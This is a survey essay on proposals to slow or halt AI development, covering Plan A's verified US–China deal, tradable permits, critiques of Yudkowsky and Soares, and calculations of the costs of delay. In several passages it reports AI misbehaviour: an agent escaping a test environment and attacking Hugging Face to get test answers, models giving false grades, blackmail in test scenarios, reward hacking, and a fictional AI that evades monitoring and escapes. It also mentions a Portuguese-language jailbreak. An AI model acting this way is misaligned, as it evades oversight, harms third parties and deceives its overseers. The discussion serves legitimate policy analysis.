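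They suggest two ways of doing this. Engineers could design new chips to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The other way, which is cruder and harder to hack, is for China to build its new data centres in Canada and the United States to build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would presumably wreck its chips before they arrived. China could likewise move to seize the American sites in Mongolia. The hope is that this would cause less bloodshed than missile strikes on data centres near Washington or Beijing. If Canada or Mongolia declined, Kokotajlo says, another country would probably accept in return for money and influence.

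A government that destroyed its rival's chips would have to expect to lose its own. Kokotajlo wants the consequence to be that severe, so that states would destroy chips to stop an intelligence explosion but not to win a trade dispute. The researcher Tom Davidson has questioned whether a government would sacrifice so much of its economy to punish a violation.

Plan A needs this arrangement more than a halt would, because a halt would not produce the extra data centres. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, argues that building them is wise only if fast scaling brings large benefits and both verification and the means of destruction are reliable.

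### Tradable permits

The authors expect AI to speed up growth so much that growth itself could upset the balance of power. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. America's would multiply by 2.5 each year and China's by 2, so the ratio between them would rise by a quarter annually and reach about nine times its starting value after ten years (1.25¹⁰).

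To prevent this, the countries in the deal would cap their production of robots and compute and issue permits up to the cap. A company that wanted another robot would need a permit, which it could buy from a company that valued it less. In the scenario, the American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and computing power equal to five billion H100 chips, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. AI-driven industry would also have to stay inside special economic zones where all the parties could monitor it, partly in case somebody used the new technology to make weapons.

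The price of permits would determine how many robots each company could have, but the two governments would still have to divide the total between them. A per-person limit would favour China, while one based on existing robots would favour whichever country had more when the deal began.

### The lettered alternatives

The authors compare Plan A with four other courses that an American president might take.

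| Plan | What would happen |
|---|---|
| D ("do nothing" or "default") | Companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can |
| C ("burn the lead") | The United States regulates, but delays development by no more than a few months so as to stay ahead of China |
| B | As in Plan C, but the United States also tries to hold China back, possibly by sabotage |
| A | A verified deal allows slow development, with pauses |
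| S ("shut it all down") | Countries agree to create no new AI models, though existing ones can keep running |

In the sketches of Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. The race continues in all three, so the main choice for anyone who wants much more time is between Plans A and S.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2026 that restraint is valuable but has real drawbacks, which can be reason enough to reject a particular way of slowing down. Kokotajlo makes this kind of argument for Plan A over Plan S. He expects a complete stop to break down eventually, after which the race would resume at full speed. If a covert project existed, it would keep advancing while the rest of the world was stopped. Under Plan A, the open projects could go just fast enough to stay ahead of it. Plan S would also give up much of what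 expert-level AI could do for medicine and prosperity.

Alexander adds two risks that grow the longer a delay lasts. Better chips and algorithms make secret training easier, a problem that Scher and colleagues want to address by restricting research. And while people wait for safer AI, they remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent. He concludes that a delay should last decades at most.

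These arguments weigh against a very long stop more than a short one. The authors accept this, and the version of Plan S they like best would stop development for several years while people planned a safe way to resume. They recommend Plan S to anyone who thinks that a deal would be stable and that more capable AI would add little to safety in its early years. Kokotajlo said he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that such deals could last for decades. One of the AI Futures Project authors wrote in the discussion of the plan's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

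### What companies could begin on their own

Plan A depends on two governments, but a company could start Amodei's plan by itself. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Two months earlier, AI company employees had published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

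Embedded evaluators would let outsiders see what a company was doing, but they would not slow development. The second and third steps would, and those need the agreement of others. *AViD Workshop 2026*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would prefer to slow down collectively, but that competition makes it unattractive for any of them to do so alone.

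Kokotajlo also suggests that, in the years before a deal, American law could require companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and development. He thinks some researchers at the companies would welcome such a limit. He told 80,000 Hours that progress at half the present speed would still be among the fastest technological changes in history. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it.

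### Where supporters of a halt disagree

The two camps disagree about how capable AI should become before development stops. The draft treaty sets its limit below the current frontier, while Plan A would let development continue until AI matched the best human experts. On the scenario's default path, where nobody slows development, AI goes from that level to superintelligence in only two months. If development paused there, people would have very little time to react if the deal collapsed or AI proved harder to control than expected. Anyone who accepts Scher's comparison with driving towards a cliff in fog would want to stop much earlier.

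They also disagree about whether new AI methods should be published. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement wanted governments to punish researchers for spreading them, and put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 per cent if the companies carry on roughly as they have. The draft treaty would ban publishing such methods for the same reason, which is that efficient algorithms could make controls on large data centres useless. One of Plan A's authors replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI. The commenter's objection has some force against Plan A, which publishes algorithms by design. The plan does try to hold back algorithmic progress, but covert projects could also use anything researchers discovered.

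Another commenter proposed a middle course of heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve. The commenter thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also avoid building up the stock of new data centres that makes the collapse of Plan A so dangerous.

The difference over whether a plan needs an exit is partly one of emphasis, since Scher and colleagues also describe conditions for ending a halt. Plan A predicts that any agreement will fail sooner or later, and so calls for deciding in advance what it should achieve before then. A commenter who shared Yudkowsky's hope of raising human intelligence during a halt argued that wiser people should make the later decisions about superintelligence. A co-author of Plan A replied that raising the whole population's intelligence within 30 years was almost impossible, and that enhanced people might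 race to superintelligence faster.

The hardest disagreement to settle is over whether AI can be trusted to help with alignment. Kokotajlo shares some of Scher and colleagues' doubts and warns that a capable misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to. He also cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Plan A's data centres would have much stronger defences than that environment, but they would have to contain more capable systems for years.

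Confinement would not ensure that the AIs did honest work either. Researchers would have to tell good alignment research from plausible sabotage and sincere mistakes. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors conceded that making AIs philosophically competent enough for the task "may be very difficult", and wished that the team had thought about it more carefully. The team hopes that many people would make progress on the problem if they had years of access to AI at about human level.

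That hope matters because Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves. He thinks a billion aligned AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could plausibly do so in a few years. If people could not trust those AIs, Plan A would lose its main safety reason for developing them, and the case for Plan S would be stronger by Plan A's own test.

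## The objection that superintelligence need not be fatal

Plan A accepts much of Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the danger but disputes the remedy. Many reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* dispute the account itself. They doubt that anyone has shown that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and they think the demand for an immediate worldwide halt depends on that premise. Few of them regard AI as safe. Several think it could well cause a catastrophe and object mainly to Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty and the policy they base on it.

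### Whether the argument needs a sudden leap

Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for Asterisk magazine, that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps quickly from below human ability to above it at most intellectual tasks. She counts only two sentences about this idea, both in the introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue at length that humanity will get only one real try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this makes failure nearly certain only if earlier systems are too different for researchers to learn anything useful from them. If each generation of AI resembles the one before, researchers can study weaker systems and correct their methods as they go.

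Collier thinks the record suggests that AI progresses gradually. It has improved fast, but along fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but Collier notes that it has already spent plenty of time in between. She also points out that he was predicting extinction in the 2000s, when he expected programmers to build AI by hand. He now supports the same prediction with the fact that nobody builds it that way, which makes her suspect that he uses evidence only when it suits him.

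Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the AI takeover story in their book without a fast takeoff. The story's AI, Sable, cannot improve itself much until well after humanity has lost control. Harms also says they consider present research insufficient, not irrelevant. He compares the situation to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers already know a good deal about spacecraft, but they would have only one chance to deflect it. A weak AI that tried to take over and failed would teach people something, but it would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

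Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, illustrated the point with a general who receives one new soldier a day. The general's army grows smoothly, but tests of his loyalty while he is too weak to stage a coup do not reliably show what he will do once he is strong enough.

In the discussion that followed, Collier withdrew her claim that the book's argument requires an intelligence explosion, but maintained that it requires a radical break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors. It looked to her like such a break when Sable thought for sixteen hours and came up with a workable escape plan. Another commenter answered that Sable's methods all extend existing ones, and that the book mentions models that had thought about avoiding retraining as early as 2024. He also corrected her statement that Sable invented its own non-verbal way of reasoning, since its engineers had built that in. A third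 commenter thought her objection still held after the correction, because Sable does develop a new way of thinking that both makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring at the same moment.

Harms is right that even if AI improves gradually, there will be a first system that could overpower humanity if it tried, and nobody will have tested their methods on such a system before. But whether the first try would fail depends on how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems still holds for stronger ones, and Harms himself says it is hard to tell how similar they will be. Harms uses "one shot" to mean one try at the case that could be fatal, while Collier uses it to mean one opportunity to learn.

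Collier also questions whether there is a single level of intelligence at which an AI could take over the world. She expects a wide range in which AIs surpass human experts but cannot defeat humanity alone. The outcome would then depend on how people and other AIs respond. Biologists she consulted were very sceptical that an AI could design the weapons in such takeover stories without long series of real experiments. She would accept the claim that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she objects that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to prove a much stronger one.

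Those who expect gradual progress do not rule out a sudden takeoff. In 2018 Paul Christiano, the researcher who probably did most to popularise the gradual view, still put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30 per cent.

### MacAskill's criticisms and the reply that misread them

The philosopher William MacAskill made several of the same complaints in a short review on Twitter, and added a more basic one about evolution. He argued that engineers can deliberately train an AI to keep its goals in unfamiliar conditions and test whether it does, whereas nothing guided natural selection to produce creatures that would keep maximising their offspring once they had contraceptives. He also rejected the argument that human-friendly goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. Most directions in which one can fire a gun miss the target, he wrote, but that is little evidence about whether someone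 who is aiming will miss.

In a later post, Harms agreed that engineers could do this, but predicted that the first company to build human-level AI would not put much effort into it. He had expected any powerful AI with slightly wrong goals to be catastrophic, but he accepted MacAskill's distinction between imperfect alignment in general and the kind that leads an AI to overthrow humanity. An AI that was nearly but not perfectly willing to let people correct it might let them fix its remaining faults, even if it could seize power. Harms still doubted that companies would produce such an AI without far more restriction and care than he saw in them.

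MacAskill and Harms did not settle whether people could strike bargains with a misaligned AI. MacAskill imagined a superintelligence that values only paperclips but prefers a guaranteed quantity of resources to an even chance of double or nothing. Such an AI might accept a salary rather than risk a revolt. Harms considered a case in which people offer the AI half the stars in return for its help. It would have a 99 per cent chance of getting its half if it cooperated and a 70 per cent chance of getting everything if it rebelled. An AI that valued stars in proportion to their number would rebel, since cooperation would be worth 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5, and rebellion 0.7 × 1, or 0.7. If it valued them by the square root of its share, cooperation would be worth 0.99 × 0.707, or about 0.70, and it would be almost exactly indifferent. The value of extra stars would have to fall off more steeply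 than that for the AI to prefer cooperation.

Harms thinks the greater difficulty is that people would have to know whether the AI was lying about its side of the bargain, which they cannot currently do. The AI would also have to trust them not to replace it. One of MacAskill's collaborators conceded in reply that risk aversion helps only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to revolt successfully. He thought this plausible for moderately powerful AIs, whose work might then make stronger ones safe. The proposal therefore covers the period before the critical moment, and something else is needed for the period after it.

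In his reply to MacAskill, Bensinger wrongly took him to be urging governments to sit back while companies raced to superintelligence, and to oppose even the monitoring of compute. MacAskill answered that he held neither view. He put the chance of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent, called the present situation crazy, and wanted "everything and the kitchen sink", including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He admitted that his sentence about regulation was poorly worded. Bensinger apologised for the misunderstanding, and Harms apologised for not pushing back harder when he saw a draft.

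MacAskill expects AI research to accelerate once AI can do all of it. His best guess is that three to five years of progress would then take one year, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a much larger acceleration. This is still rapid, though slower than Yudkowsky expects.

With the misunderstanding cleared up, they still disagree about where the burden of proof lies. MacAskill asks how anyone can be confident that all other work, including work done with the help of near-human AI, will fall so far short that only a moratorium makes a real difference. A commenter asked in reply how anyone can be confident that such work will be enough. Neither kind of confidence has much support, and this much ignorance counts against both Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty and going ahead as though somebody would find a solution in time.

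### The demand for evidence from actual training

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, think the book lacks evidence altogether. They note in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the book's main chapter on misalignment contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no research on real models. They ask for a theory that can be tested because it also makes predictions about weaker systems, and do not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

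In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list models that blackmailed or killed people in invented scenarios, cheated on programming tasks, praised Hitler, flattered users, or encouraged their delusions, and present this behaviour as a sign of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is recognisably human, and rare. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its makers never foresaw, and they seldom if ever catch it plotting against humanity. It could be hiding its motives, but the same suspicion could be raised about any colleague who behaves kindly.

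They also compare AI training to learning in a brain rather than to evolution. Natural selection acts on an animal only through its genes, which contain nothing of what it learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train a model, adjusts every one of its weights directly, much as learning changes a brain. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. If the comparison holds, developers should get roughly what they train for.

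A commenter who signs as S.K. answered them in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. argued that no existing AI could take over the world or survive without people, so one that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. S.K. added that some models have habits that are hard to call human, such as GPT-4o's fascination with spirals, and that human drives would not be very reassuring anyway, since humans have committed genocide. Another commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay went further and called the whole argument about alien motives a red herring, because a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish wishes would be dangerous enough.

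Barnett and colleagues make the stronger argument about evolution. Gradient descent controls a model's behaviour far more closely than natural selection controlled ours. But close control over behaviour in training does not guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere. People raised to condemn adultery sometimes commit it when they think nobody will know. Bensinger also restated the argument without relying on evolution. He wrote that training for success leaves a model with many conflicting tendencies that balance only under training conditions, and that fixes tend to be shallow. Developers once trained models in English to refuse dangerous requests, and users found that asking in Portuguese helped them get round the refusals.

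The biscuit comparison is weaker. People trust their colleagues because they have known many who could have poisoned them and did not, but nobody has met an AI that could have taken over the world and chose not to. A weak AI would be expected to behave well if its goals were good, but also if they were bad and it saw no chance of success. Good behaviour is about equally likely in either case, so it cannot show which goals the AI has. This is also a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because friendly chatbots do not support their theory either, and they have offered few other predictions that could fail.

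Transformer's *Book Review* makes nearly the opposite complaint about evidence, faulting Yudkowsky and Soares for using too little of a growing body of research. The reviewer thinks this research shows many of their concerns beginning to come true.

### The three unsettled questions

Kraus's objection is more modest than Collier's or Barnett's. He claims only that the book leaves three questions open, one of which is how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, where a fault may appear only when it is too late to repair. Kraus replies that other comparisons are possible. He contrasts nuclear weapons, which were developed from ordinary explosives, with superintelligence, whose precursors have so far been fairly harmless chat assistants.

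He considers help from AI the best reason for hope. Yudkowsky and Soares share Scher and colleagues' doubts about trusting an AI with this work, and add that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, a MIRI paper, argues more fully that any AI capable of such work must pursue goals well enough to cause a disaster if those goals are wrong. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a review that cites the paper, says the book itself asserts this without much argument. The reviewer points out that people can be trustworthy in some settings and not in others, and that the same may be true of AIs. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems clever enough to offer useful ideas and well enough aligned not to kill anyone, but useful ideas are a long way from a solution.

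Kraus also asks whether a misaligned AI would win. He notes that better security could prevent Sable, the AI in the book, from stealing its own weights and getting into biological laboratories. He adds that cheap models could watch stronger ones for signs of malice, and that billions of other AI agents might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the other agents might side with one another against people. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a true superintelligence would win. Its reviewer compares human plans for confining such a system to five-year-olds plotting to steal biscuits from their parents, and doubts that people would carry out even a perfect plan, since many already run AI-written programs without checking them.

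Even an AI that could win would need a reason to kill everyone. Transformer notes that people keep monkeys around even though they might gain by getting rid of them. A reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect of taking their forests. This supports the claim that indifference can be deadly, but the reviewer had asked why extermination would necessarily result.

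Kraus's last question is what will happen before superintelligence arrives. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, yet its makers hardly test it and nobody suspects AI when a plague breaks out. Kraus expects a society that has lived through job losses, scams and accidents involving AI to be more alert. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity responds badly to shocks. In September 2026, company heads called for a slower pace but not a halt, which gives some support to both views.

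Three open questions do not alone justify a low estimate. If a chain of three independent steps had an even chance of holding at each step, the whole chain would hold one time in eight. A reviewer who writes as Nostream estimated the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, on the grounds that accepting any one of several objections would be enough to lower it. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that breaking one chain does not remove the danger if others lead to the same outcome. An AI might, for instance, displace humanity without ever turning against it.

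### Whether advanced AI must be an agent at all

Some critics, including the AI policy researcher Séb Krier, think Yudkowsky and Soares misunderstand what superintelligence would be. These critics think advanced AI might be a collection of tools and services that people direct and that check one another, rather than a single agent with its own drives.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book builds agency into intelligence by defining it as the ability to predict and steer the world. An economist can understand a market without controlling it, and a navigation app predicts traffic but cannot drive the car. The reviewer writes that language models only predict. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online material that good prediction sometimes requires steering, as when a physicist has to run an experiment. The reviewer replies that a system without goals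 could not make those predictions. The reviewer adds that markets, societies and ecosystems would resist and surprise even a superintelligence, because nobody can calculate in advance what they will do.

The point about definitions is good. A system could conceivably be superintelligent at answering questions without having any lasting aims, and The Argument places most of the intelligent disagreement with the book on this point. It lists the claim that nobody could soon build such a system without giving it long-term goals as one of the book's undefended premises. But Reason's account of present AI is out of date. It claims that the parts of AI agents that plan and act are ordinary, readable software wrapped around a predictor. Developers now also train the models themselves to complete long tasks, so much of the planning happens in weights that nobody can read.

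A safe design does not help much if people prefer to build agents, which companies want because they can do the work of employees. A large number of AIs does not guarantee safety either. Harms points out that the book allows for thousands of superhuman systems waiting for a moment when they could all act. Competing systems might restrain one another, as Reason expects, but they might also jointly push people aside while doing so.

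If Krier's side is right that drives are optional, the natural conclusion is a narrower prohibition. MacAskill suggested in his review that governments could ban AI trained on long tasks, or sufficiently agent-like AI, and allow the rest. Bensinger replied that MIRI does not want to stop narrow AI either. He and MacAskill therefore disagree about general-purpose systems that are very capable but not obviously agents, which the draft treaty would also prohibit.

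### What recent evidence can show

Both sides have more evidence than when the book appeared. The unauthorised attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which Kokotajlo cites, shows that OpenAI could not rely on its training to keep its agents within limits or on its test environment to contain them. Kraus and others had treated tighter security as an obvious remedy, but the incident suggests that companies may not achieve it under ordinary working conditions.

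The incident is poor evidence of a wish to harm people or gain lasting power. Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it, as one of the most plausible future risks from AI. The agents attacked a real victim for the sake of a test, which fits that description. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a system trained to succeed will push through obstacles its makers meant it to respect. The two theories disagree about what happens when such a system becomes much more capable. One predicts bigger accidents of a familiar kind, which engineers can study and correct, while the other predicts that some later accident will leave nobody able to correct it. The incident can't show which prediction is right, because people caught the agents and reported on them.

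Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things, but its reviewer admits that an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic may count against this argument. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that the author would be punished for a negative verdict. The models gave positive verdicts about 74 per cent of the time. When Anthropic said instead that a positive verdict would bring punishment, the rate fell to 3 per cent. The models seem to have graded to spare the author, although their task was to judge the work. This looks like kindness, which would please those who expect AI to absorb human values from human writing, but the models also gave false reports to bring about a result that nobody had asked for. The experiment does not show whether such a preference lasts beyond the task or would lead a model to seek power.

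Barnett and colleagues observe that OpenAI's models became dramatically more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as the company released them, saw problems and fixed them. Collier adds that overt hostility of the kind Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023 had become extremely rare in ChatGPT by 2025, when it had 700 million weekly users. These gains are real, but they depend largely on people judging a model's answers. OpenAI itself warned in 2023 that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. S.K. adds that leading models can probably tell when someone is testing them, which makes good results harder to interpret even now.

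A serious failure in a present system refutes the claim that developers already have alignment under control, but it does not show that better methods are out of reach. A success shows that a method works where people can check the answers and the AI could not win a conflict, and neither condition would hold for a far more capable system.

### How low the risk would have to be

A rough calculation suggests how low the estimated risk could be and still justify a halt. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone if development continues, and *h* the chance that remains under a halt, which might break down or provoke a war. Counting only the 8.3 billion people now alive, the halt would save (*p* − *h*) × 8.3 billion lives on average. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm from delay and all other effects of the halt were as bad as 83 million deaths. The halt would then have to cut the risk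 by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. If it removed half the risk, anyone who put *p* above 2 per cent should favour it, but if it removed only a tenth, *p* would have to exceed 10 per cent. These thresholds should be much lower for anyone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent.

The threshold therefore depends at least as much on how well a halt would work as on how dangerous AI is. This helps explain why some critics who consider the risk sizeable still oppose a halt. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, to whom Harms has also replied, puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent but still calls the situation dire. MacAskill's range runs up to 40 per cent, but he doubts that a halt would remove much of that risk. Stopping the leaders could let others catch up, and more developers would then be racing if work resumed before anyone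 had solved alignment. He also fears that a badly designed scheme would concentrate control over AI in too few hands. He expects more from many smaller measures, some of them easy to adopt.

MacAskill objects partly to the campaign for a halt rather than to the halt itself. He describes talking to someone who took the risk seriously and was rich enough to double charitable spending on AI safety. This person equated AI safety with stopping AI, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed by what seemed such a dumb idea. MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was largely responsible. Bensinger answers that calling a proposal unlikely can make it unlikely, and that people who would support a halt under certain conditions should state those conditions loudly.

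Another commenter told MacAskill that his easier measures were not wins, because they would not bring the risk anywhere near a comfortable 0.1 per cent. MacAskill was judging a policy by how much it reduces the risk. By that standard, lowering the risk from 30 to 25 per cent would be a great success, since it would save over 400 million lives on average. The commenter was judging it by how much risk remains, and by that standard the same policy would be a failure. One can accept both standards by adopting the policy and still refusing to build superintelligence at the remaining risk. Harms comes close to this position when he endorses MacAskill's mixture of measures on condition that it includes shutting down advanced training runs.

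The remaining disagreement can be narrow. The Argument's reviewer thinks that nobody should be building superintelligence and that a democratic society should not allow it, but is unconvinced that there is no time to wait for clearer signs of danger. On that view, governments could prepare a halt now and impose it when the signs appear. This plan works only if the signs appear while people can still stop. That depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems about the first one strong enough to win, a question Collier and Harms left open.

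## The objection that delay does harm of its own

The earlier estimate of how dangerous AI must be to justify a halt was based on the illustrative assumption that halting would do as much harm as 83 million deaths. Some critics think the harm could be far greater. About 60 million people die every year, so if superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, a ten-year halt might lead to 600 million more deaths. Critics also warn that a temporary halt might never end, or might end in a dangerous leap. It would also keep researchers from learning how to make AI safe, they argue, and governments may be no wiser afterwards. People can hold all these views without believing that AI is harmless.

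### The people who would die waiting

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75 per cent a year, or 60 million deaths among about 8 billion people. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, extinction is the only other thing at stake, and only people now alive count, then a year's delay must lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to break even, because 0.75 per cent of 8 billion lives is also 60 million.

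The break-even point changes considerably under other assumptions. If AI would eventually prevent only half of all deaths, it drops to about 0.38 points. Slow distribution of the cures makes less difference than one might expect, because a year's delay postpones the whole programme and so still loses a year of its full benefit. The break-even point also drops if AI would still be dangerous after the wait. If the risk were still 50 per cent, the break-even point would again be about 0.38 points, because an earlier launch would have had roughly an even chance of killing the people who died waiting.

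Age matters too, since most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose they would otherwise have lived another ten years on average, while the average person would lose forty years to extinction. A death from waiting then counts for a quarter as much as a death from extinction, and the break-even point is about 0.19. But if superintelligence could make old people young again, they would lose as much by dying as anyone else, and the break-even point returns to 0.75.

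The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a much more impatient conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it succeeded, because their yearly risk of dying would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33 per cent.

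That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people will build it eventually. Bostrom therefore also asks how long it is worth waiting while research makes AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after it, *p*₀ the chance that it would kill everyone if launched today, and *r* the rate at which that chance shrinks. The launch date that gives people now alive the most years of life is

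*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

Bostrom sets *m*₀, the annual risk of death, at 2.5 per cent because a constant risk of that size gives people an average of 40 more years. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, though he has not fully worked out why their estimates differ. One reason is that the risk of dying is low in youth and rises with age. At a constant 2.5 per cent, 22 per cent of people now alive would die within ten years, compared with about 7 per cent at today's death rate.

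| Chance of extinction if launched today | Yearly fall in that chance | Best delay at 2.5% mortality | Best delay at 0.75% mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The last column somewhat exaggerates the longer delays, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older. Even so, the mortality assumption alone can turn a wait of months into one of about a decade. It also affects how much risk of extinction people should accept at launch. If that risk falls by 10 per cent a year, it is best to launch once it reaches about 19 per cent under Bostrom's mortality rate, or 6 per cent under the lower rate. The first figure is nearly twice the 10 per cent that the treaty's drafters call unacceptable.

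Bostrom also varies other assumptions. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because the extra centuries are worth less to them, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that they want it to begin soon. Risk-averse people should also wait longer. Giving priority to the worst off is a reason to move faster, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. Effective treatments for ageing that did not depend on superintelligence would make a much longer delay worthwhile.

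Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a preface to the forum version, he adds that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising the risk of extinction, but left it out because of length.

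Carlsmith calls it a glaring moral mistake to ignore future people when the whole future is at risk. If they count, civilisation's survival matters most, and the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something other than AI destroys it in the meantime. Carlsmith puts that chance at about 0.1 per cent a year, so a year's delay would be justified if it cut the danger from AI by at least a tenth of a percentage point. He thinks delay could easily achieve this each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He also warns advocates of restraint against demanding something close to proof of safety, because the last small reductions in risk might not justify the extra delay.

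Bostrom himself argued two decades ago that a delay of over 10 million years could be justified if it cut the risk to humanity's future by one percentage point. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, disputes the assumptions behind that conclusion. Those assumptions include treating people now alive as replaceable and valuing two colonised galaxies at exactly twice as much as one. Someone who rejects them can still care about future generations, but will not accept an arbitrarily long delay for their sake.

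Advocates of slowing down also reply that a halt would not take away existing AI. 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that businesses and researchers could keep finding new uses for today's models, which might still transform science and medicine. This reduces the harm of delay but doesn't remove it. If present AI could eventually prevent a third of all deaths, superintelligence could prevent at most the other two thirds, and the break-even point would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 points. The draft treaty's exceptions for medical technology could reduce the harm a little further.

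### Whether a temporary pause would end

In his 2023 essay, written while the six-month pause was still under discussion, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal limits that held back advanced AI for more than ten years and had no fixed end date. He described three ways this could happen. Governments might pass an indefinite ban because they feared the technology, as many have done with human cloning. They might extend a ban they had meant to be short. Germany declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it became part of a programme to close all the country's nuclear plants. Or governments might regulate so strictly that development remained legal but hardly anyone could do it. Barnett saw something like this in American nuclear power, whose capacity has barely grown since 1990.

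He thinks a pause would be especially hard to end if companies first had to prove their systems safe. He doubts anyone could meet that standard within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. Groups with other reasons to dislike AI, such as workers afraid for their jobs, might also fight to keep the pause in place.

The economist Robin Hanson objects to the word "pause" because he thinks the rules could last a very long time. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, he argues that they would stay in force as long as regulators remain concerned, and that nobody has much reason to expect dramatic gains in controlling AI soon. In *This Time Is Always Different*, he says he knows of no committee that had the power to hold back a change until it seemed good and later let it go ahead. He writes that such bodies have "typically just blocked change indefinitely".

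Barnett's own examples of moratoriums that ended quickly include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. But each covered a narrow field of science. Germany may be the better comparison for a worldwide halt, which would involve rival governments, large industries and a frightened public.

Bostrom describes how a halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Leaders who are neither old nor ill may always prefer to wait a few more decades, much as a swimmer may keep putting off getting into cold water for another minute, and their successors may feel the same. Competition would normally end the delay, but a single international body with wide discretion could keep extending it. The draft treaty's Executive Council, which acts by consensus, would be roughly such a body.

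In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) makes a more recent version of the argument, claiming that only cheaper computing and growing investment drive AI forward. On this view, investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period in which funding dries up. Never developing superintelligence, wolajacy argues, would be worse than running even a moderate risk of extinction.

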